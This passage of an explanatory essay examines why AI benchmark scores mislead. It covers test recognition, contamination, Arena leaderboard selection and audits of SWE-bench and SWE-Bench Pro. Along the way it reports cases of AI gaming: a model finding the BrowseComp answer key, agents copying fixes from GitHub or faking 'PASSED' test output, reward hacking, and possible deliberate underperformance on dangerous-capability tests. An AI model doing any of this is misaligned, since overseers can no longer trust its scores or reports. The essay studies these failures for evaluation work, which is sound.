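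But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc puzzles almost perfectly. If it had made one mistake in every 40 moves, it would have failed more than half of them, so its mistakes must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew. The failures on 11-move River Crossing puzzles also need another explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few such puzzles in training.

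The two sides were also measuring different abilities. A model can write the program by reproducing the standard procedure, which appears in many textbooks, but to list the moves it must carry out that procedure hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. It is reasonable to test this, but their results show only that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text and also failed some short puzzles, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they drew.

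### What newer models do on the puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, again without tools. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty, where the other four failed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on River Crossing, where the earlier models had failed at 11 moves. Most models still failed at the highest levels of most puzzles.

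Format may also explain some of these failures. Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when an answer is incomplete or their program can't read it, so the label covers formatting errors as well as failed reasoning. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems through the sixth level but got no further than the first level of Sudoku, where it had to return the grid as a string of 81 characters. Because the model can handle hard logic problems, its trouble with Sudoku probably has another cause, and the string format is an obvious candidate.

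All six models are now at least a generation old, so the study's results are not an upper bound on what current models can do. Agents with tools already complete much longer procedures. By April 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which has 32 steps.

### The most a model can do and what users get

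Risk assessors need to know the most a model can do, so they should test it with a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The higher rate is the relevant one because an attacker could easily afford 50 million tokens. AISI's runs with that many cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

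A larger budget can use more tokens per success. In AISI's example, the small budget would use 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 0.05), and the large one up to 167 million. An attacker with many easy targets might therefore prefer short runs. But about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens, and very short runs are unlikely to solve those tasks, however many are tried.

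An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so a harness that gives the model this feedback is still fairly realistic. But someone who asks a chatbot an expert question usually can't tell it whether its answer is correct, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is a poor guide to the help they would get. A test that uses default settings and allows one answer per question is a better guide.

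Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. A standard harness is the same for every model, but it may suit some models better than others. Tuning the harness for each model avoids this problem but risks overfitting the harness to the test.

Even extensive efforts to draw out a model's capabilities establish only a minimum for what it can do. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness and expect more elaborate methods to achieve more. On Terminal-Bench and AISI's shorter hacking tasks, every model was still improving at the highest limit they tried.

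### Models that recognise a test

Many models can distinguish tests from real use, though testers usually assume that a model behaves the same way in both. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and agent sessions came from tests and which came from real use. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

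The form of the question affects this measurement too. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of records from two benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind the records, but more than 89% when they asked about the records' origin.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one safety evaluation. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that models mentioned a possible test in 19% of single-turn episodes with visible reasoning, but in only 6% of those where the model acted step by step. Most of these mentions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

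It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. One model reasoned that refusing might be the right response to a simulated test, then carried out the instruction anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes similarly mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

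A good safety score from an easily recognised test is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the same score from a realistic one. Recognising a test could also make a model's ability score too high or too low. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and found the answer key. A model could also recognise a test of a dangerous ability and fail it on purpose. More tokens or better tools would not raise its score, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

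## How developers optimise for a test

Although a model can only infer that it is being tested, its developer knows which benchmarks customers, investors and journalists will look at and can prepare the model for them. This preparation can make the model more useful or only raise its score.

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned, including school tests among his examples, that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more people will distort both the number and the activity it tracks. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on British universities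 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Writers often credit it to Goodhart, as Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) does.

Goodhart's law doesn't cover how a measure becomes unreliable. Benchmark scores can rise in at least four ways without a matching improvement in practical use, and each needs a different check.

| Route | Where the extra points come from | A check that would expose it |
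|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Memory of the test's questions or answers | New questions in the same form |
| Training on the form of the test | Practice with that kind of question | The same questions in another form, or equal practice for every model |
| Picking the best of many entries | Luck in one round of scoring | Scoring the chosen entry again |
| Satisfying the scorer | Answers that pass without being right | A different scorer, or a person, checking the same answers |

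### Contamination

If the gas-bill question and its answer are in a model's training data, the model can reply "£30" without doing the sum. The developer may have included them unintentionally, because many benchmarks are public and much training data comes from the web.

Developers often check for contamination by searching the training data for passages identical to test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that this is not enough. The search misses paraphrased questions and training sets derived from the benchmark without copying its words. Closely related material can also appear in both the training set and the test. If a test-maker writes ten questions about one lease and puts five of them in the training set, a model can learn facts about the lease that help it answer the five in the test.

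A more thorough check compares meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and GSM8K. It looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. For tests with a simulated user, it compared the user's whole scenario, including requirements the user reveals gradually. But such a check covers only the new training tasks, not the underlying model's pretraining data.

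The score can also leak information about the answers, as *BAITBENCH* notes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports only the total. A developer submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. These answers should score about 60% on this benchmark, but only 50% on new questions. In practice, developers submit answers from real models instead of random ones, but they try many versions on the same test and keep the changes that raise the score, which can have a similar effect.

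### Training on the form of the test

A model can be trained on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark without ever having seen the benchmark's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it misconduct. Some developers mix instructions and answers into the pretraining data or rewrite part of that data as questions and answers. Others choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

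The researchers wanted to know how much of newer models' lead came from such practice. They took 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention these methods. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no later training as chatbots. The researchers then fitted the scores to

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

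Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero, mostly because the older models gained far more from the extra training.

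The researchers also created such a lead deliberately by training copies of the older models on the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Training both groups further cut the difference to 0.6 points.

These results alone don't separate practice with the test format from a better grasp of the subject, since a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics. Comparing answer formats gives better evidence. In a cloze test, the model isn't shown a list of options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used both multiple-choice and cloze formats for MMLU and two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

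| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they had to pick from a list, even though the questions and models were the same in both formats. Memorising the questions would probably have helped them in the cloze format too, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

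Some of the progress is still real, because the comparison holds training compute constant and so hides the benefit of training small models on more text. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but costs much more to run. A company that plans to train a base model further for its own purpose can largely ignore a lead that disappears after training on tasks like those in the test. But someone who uses a finished model benefits from that training if their work resembles the test.

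The experiment also bears on the dispute about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models. The older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they started to beat it at about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as many. Some smaller models had apparently failed because they couldn't handle the format. Switching to the Brier score, one of the smooth metrics discussed earlier, did not remove the jump.

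Benchmarks that test whether agents learn from experience have to control this kind of practice. *GDPevo* (2026) has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. If the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, an agent can improve by reusing a template. If they have nothing in common with the test, the agent can't learn anything useful from them. *GDPevo* therefore spreads rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the test tasks.

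### Picking the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, seems harder to prepare for because it has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

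On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard they studied.

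Private testing can raise a published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, whose typical size is the standard error, and the developer publishes the highest score, which has the largest upward error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all N scores are less than z standard errors too high is Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard errors. With ten versions, this chance is one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, so z is 1.5. The best of ten equally good versions therefore has an even chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors too high, and its average excess is 1.54 standard errors.

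| Equally good entries | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The 11 points come from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. Four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference is well within what chance would produce, as LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from it.

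The operators, then called LMArena, estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 entries with 3,000 votes. This is compatible with the table because more votes reduce the standard error. An 11-point advantage corresponds to winning fewer than 52 votes in 100.

Singh and colleagues' simulations had produced much larger gains, though the paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 points for twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Errors in Arena's votes alone could not plausibly add 100 points, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them.

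Singh and colleagues found such a difference when they entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. LMArena considers it a benefit if private testing helps a developer find the version people prefer. It also argues that votes cast after release soon remove the part of a score that is due to luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the excess, provided all votes count equally.

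Fresh votes can't show whether the version Arena's visitors like best is also best elsewhere. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was customised to appeal to human voters and differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Private versions also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every question visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The questions are useful preparation because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

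To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that the ArenaHard result is weak evidence about human votes because a language model did the judging. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. They interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena, but MMLU tests knowledge, so its scores could stay flat even if the Arena data taught the model to answer ordinary requests better. Testing the model on people's requests from another source would settle whether the gain was specific to Arena.

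The rules have changed since, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators began listing retired models publicly in June 2025 and releasing all the votes behind the leaderboard in July. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can still test several private versions, and Arena sends the results only to that developer. If the developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the entry if it is not. The April 2026 version of the rules, Arena's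 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, but the current rules no longer mention this.

These changes address the luck and substitutions like Meta's, but a developer can still try many versions and release the one that Arena's visitors prefer.

### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

A scorer checks for a sign that the task is done, such as a matching number or a passed test, and a model can sometimes produce the sign without doing the task. Suppose the gas-bill scorer accepts any reply that contains "30". A model that lists every whole number from 1 to 100 passes without dividing the bill. Researchers call this reward hacking when a model does it to earn a reward in training or a score in a test.

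The common flaws involve what the agent can access and what the scorer relies on. If the agent works on the same machine that holds the answers or the tests, it may be able to read or change them. A scorer may also rely on a file or report that the agent wrote. When a language model is the judge, confident wording may lead it to pass unfinished work.

New questions would expose contamination but not these flaws, because the same trick works on every question with the same scorer. A tester can look for the flaws by submitting an empty or deliberately wrong solution, which should get no credit. *BAITBENCH* instead plants shortcuts on purpose.

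The developer may not know about the trick, especially if it arises in training. A model that uses it to pass a flawed test gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training reinforces both behaviours. If a benchmark uses the same kind of scorer, both behaviours will raise the score.

### The case for competitive benchmarks

Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, describes how much benchmarks have shaped AI research. In 1987, a US government benchmark for speech recognition showed that the leading AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones, and AI lost funding partly as a result. In 2012, a neural network's success on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, started the boom in deep learning.

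Hardt, who also worked on the experiment with equal training, accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay introducing Hardt's 2025 book of the same name, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend keeping test questions secret, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed on them for years. The methods that won on ImageNet also performed better outside it, even though this practice should have made the results worthless.

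Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. A model's accuracy may fall from 80% on one set of pictures to 65% on another, but the better model usually stays ahead. Researchers found that models ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in only ten categories. They also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

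This is good evidence that competition doesn't necessarily ruin a benchmark. If every competitor's score is inflated by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But in the ImageNet comparisons, researchers could give every design the same training data. Language models' training differs and is often secret, so one model may have been trained far more for the test than another.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to restore those conditions. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks and trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own practice questions, 1,464 copies in all. They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking, using Kendall's τ:

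τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Without the extra training, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average (τ = 0.52). With it, they agreed on about 88% (τ = 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so differences in the skills tested do not fully explain the earlier disagreement.

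The result supports Hardt's view that uneven preparation hides a stable ranking of models. It is unclear how far this applies to the leading models. None of the 61 models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, and the smallest had 70 million, so many pairs differed hugely in size and should be easy to rank. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. Outsiders also can't usually give a company's closed model the same training as its rivals. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a guide to what a model could do after further training, and still recommend ordinary tests for models that people will use as they are.

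Equal training may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models the competition as a game and proves that current benchmarks can leave developers without a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If the tester trains every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks models by their underlying quality. One explanation is that developers gain little from practising for the test if the tester will give every rival the same practice.

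Hardt concedes that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, as most language model benchmarks now do. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weaker models then join the leaderboard. They come last on the first two tasks but rank between B and A on the third. A is now fourth on that task, so its average rank worsens to 2.00 and B takes the lead at 1.67, even though neither model has changed.

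### Making realistic tests the new target

If developers will always prepare for the test, evaluators can choose one that rewards skills that are also useful outside it. A model trained to ask for missing facts in simulated conversations may also ask real customers for them. Some newer models lose much less performance on code in split conversations, which may be an example of such a gain.

Arena's history is a reason for caution about realistic tests. It is more realistic than MMLU because real people ask its questions and judge the replies, but AI developers still found ways to prepare for its particular users. Those users lean towards software developers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

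Even when a task is realistic, its scoring rule can distort the result. Arena now also ranks agents, partly by how reliably they use the command line. In autumn 2026 it changed this measure to count failures per command, so that a session without failures helps a model's score. Many models moved in the ranking, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A ranking can therefore change without the sessions becoming any more or less realistic.

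Microsoft's article makes the same complaint about coding benchmarks. Fixing a reported bug in a well-known project is real work, but it is also a test format, and models may improve at it faster than at building a feature with a company's private code. The article doesn't measure this. It advises companies to compare models on five to ten of their own tasks, which developers can't have trained for. This is a sensible first check, but ten tasks are too few to choose between models of similar ability. A model that succeeds on 70% of such tasks would have about a 15% chance of completing five or fewer out of ten.

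In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Developers have reliable methods for raising almost any score, so a flaw in a realistic test will matter more once they start to target that test. For instance, a test whose simulated user always supplies a missing fact when asked would reward a model for asking about everything.

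Training carried over between database and software tasks in HiL-Bench, but both used the same kind of simulated colleague and scoring, so the trained model may have partly learned how that colleague behaves. A developer could check this by holding back a whole format as well as a set of questions, training the model on simulated conversations and testing it with real people who have not seen the script.

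## SWE-bench from launch to replacement

For about two years, developers routinely reported a score on SWE-bench or its Verified subset when they announced new models. Several groups have since checked the tasks and the agents' answers one by one, so we can compare the errors that raised the scores with those that lowered them.

### Turning a bug report into a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected pull requests that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying each fix, and kept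 only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

An agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scorer applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix, and they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The rest passed both before and after the human fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

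The method takes little work because the projects' developers have already written the issue, the fix and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check their own fix. Such a test may lower scores by failing a correct patch that works differently, or raise them by passing a wrong patch whose error falls outside the one case it checks.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best model at launch, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote each patch in one reply, without running any code, from files chosen by a keyword search, so it was not working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%. In 2024, SWE-agent, the first agent for software engineering, reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website.

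OpenAI suspected that unfair tasks were holding scores down. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In one task, a user complained that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

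OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious flaw. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some fair ones. The final 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

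| Date | Benchmark | System | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 2.0% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Best agent | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| December 2024 | Verified | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best model | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best model | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

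The last result surprised one commenter in *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, who had thought it clear that scores would level off well below 100%.

### Wrong patches that passed

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for tasks that were unfair to the agent. They could also report tests that incorrect solutions could easily pass, but this was not one of their two main questions.

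Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 that had passed all the tests in the original benchmark.

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Weak tests passed a wrong, incomplete or misplaced fix | 78 | 31.1% |
| Correct fix without either problem | 91 | 36.3% |

One bug report for the mathematics library SymPy leaked the solution by including the exact code that fixed the bug. Of the 112 tasks in Verified that SWE-agent passed, 33% had leaked solutions and 22% had weak tests, so the human screening had not removed these flaws.

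Aleithan and colleagues overstate the correction when they conclude that the agent's resolve rate on the full benchmark should fall from 12.47% to 3.97%. The 12.47% represents 286 tasks, but they examined only 251 patches, equivalent to 10.9%, after setting aside 35 tasks because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. A leaked solution also makes a task easier without making the patch wrong. Removing only the 78 patches that got through weak tests gives about 7.5%. The count of leaks may also be too high, since it includes solutions in the comments below an issue, while agents receive only the original issue text, according to OpenAI's description of the benchmark.

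In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches by having GPT-4o write extra tests and running them on both the human fix and the agents' patches. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. One task is to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when it fits a curve. The original test covers only data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch passed that test but gave an error when only x had a missing value.

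The researchers also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. It misread the names of tests whose output ran over two lines, so it sometimes missed a failure. Weak tests and this fault together let 345 wrong patches pass, 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 169 on Verified.

The 169 patches came from 45 agents, so each agent lost fewer than four tasks on average, or less than one percentage point. Amazon's agent, the leader in December 2024, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with an agent from the company devlo. Many agents had such close scores that these small drops changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. The real number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the method finds only mistakes that GPT-4o's extra tests trigger.

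Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 patches that had passed Verified's tests but failed a tougher set called SWE-ABS. At least seven were correct but had failed because the new tests required details that weren't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function.

### Why OpenAI stopped using Verified

The best score on Verified rose by only six points in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining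 5.1% had other flaws.

One task is to improve the code checker Pylint. The task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A working patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of Verified. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later, although no model could score above about 84% if all 82 tasks were impossible. It failed about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones.

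Contamination, OpenAI's second reason for dropping Verified, is one way a model could do this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, on the web framework Django, needed a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some human fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

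A model that has seen a fix can therefore pass an over-strict test, because it can reproduce the name the test expects. OpenAI's examples are good evidence that models have memorised some tasks, but they don't show how much this raises their scores. Anthropic argued that memorisation did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. According to *Section 6*, a page of outside notes on the model's system card, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed stable when Anthropic filtered out answers that looked memorised. Such a filter could still miss a patch that is original apart from one memorised name.

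Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. It had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, with longer instructions written by people. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

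In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure is probably lower than OpenAI's because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy to pass as broken, and the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

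The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a repaired version in October. The researchers reviewed all 731 tasks, discarded 89 and kept 642, 391 of them after repairs. If a hidden test checked something that the instructions left out, an engineer added the requirement to the instructions without explaining how to meet it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the new text. The researchers kept the edit only if that solution passed the tests. They never loosened a test to match the instructions, and usually discarded a task if the test was at fault.

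| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Defects that usually lower scores affected 403 tasks, and defects that raise them affected 56, though some of these defects may never have changed a grade. For 223 of the tasks with faulty grading, the engineers edited only grading files, for instance so that the scorer ran just the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests.

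Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, resolves 87.2%. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of the repairs, because the models are newer and 89 tasks are gone. Dan and colleagues don't report overall scores for the same systems on the old version.

They do give examples of repairs that raised scores. On the old version, Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 failed 44 runs because they had edited a file that the scorer also needed to change. No runs failed for this reason after the repair. Another task involves listing the applications on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the engineers stated that ".app" should be removed. They then tried five systems, and all five solved it.

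Other changes lowered scores by preventing cheating. One leading model had copied human fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of them. The loss of 114 tasks equals almost 16 percentage points on the old benchmark, far more than the wrong patches in *UTBoost* had added to any leading agent's score. It is unclear how much other models gained from copying. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs.

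V2 cuts off internet access while the agent works and then applies its patch to a fresh copy of the project. Previously, an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues acknowledge that V2 can't stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests check what a program does, but maintainers also care whether other people can read and extend the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

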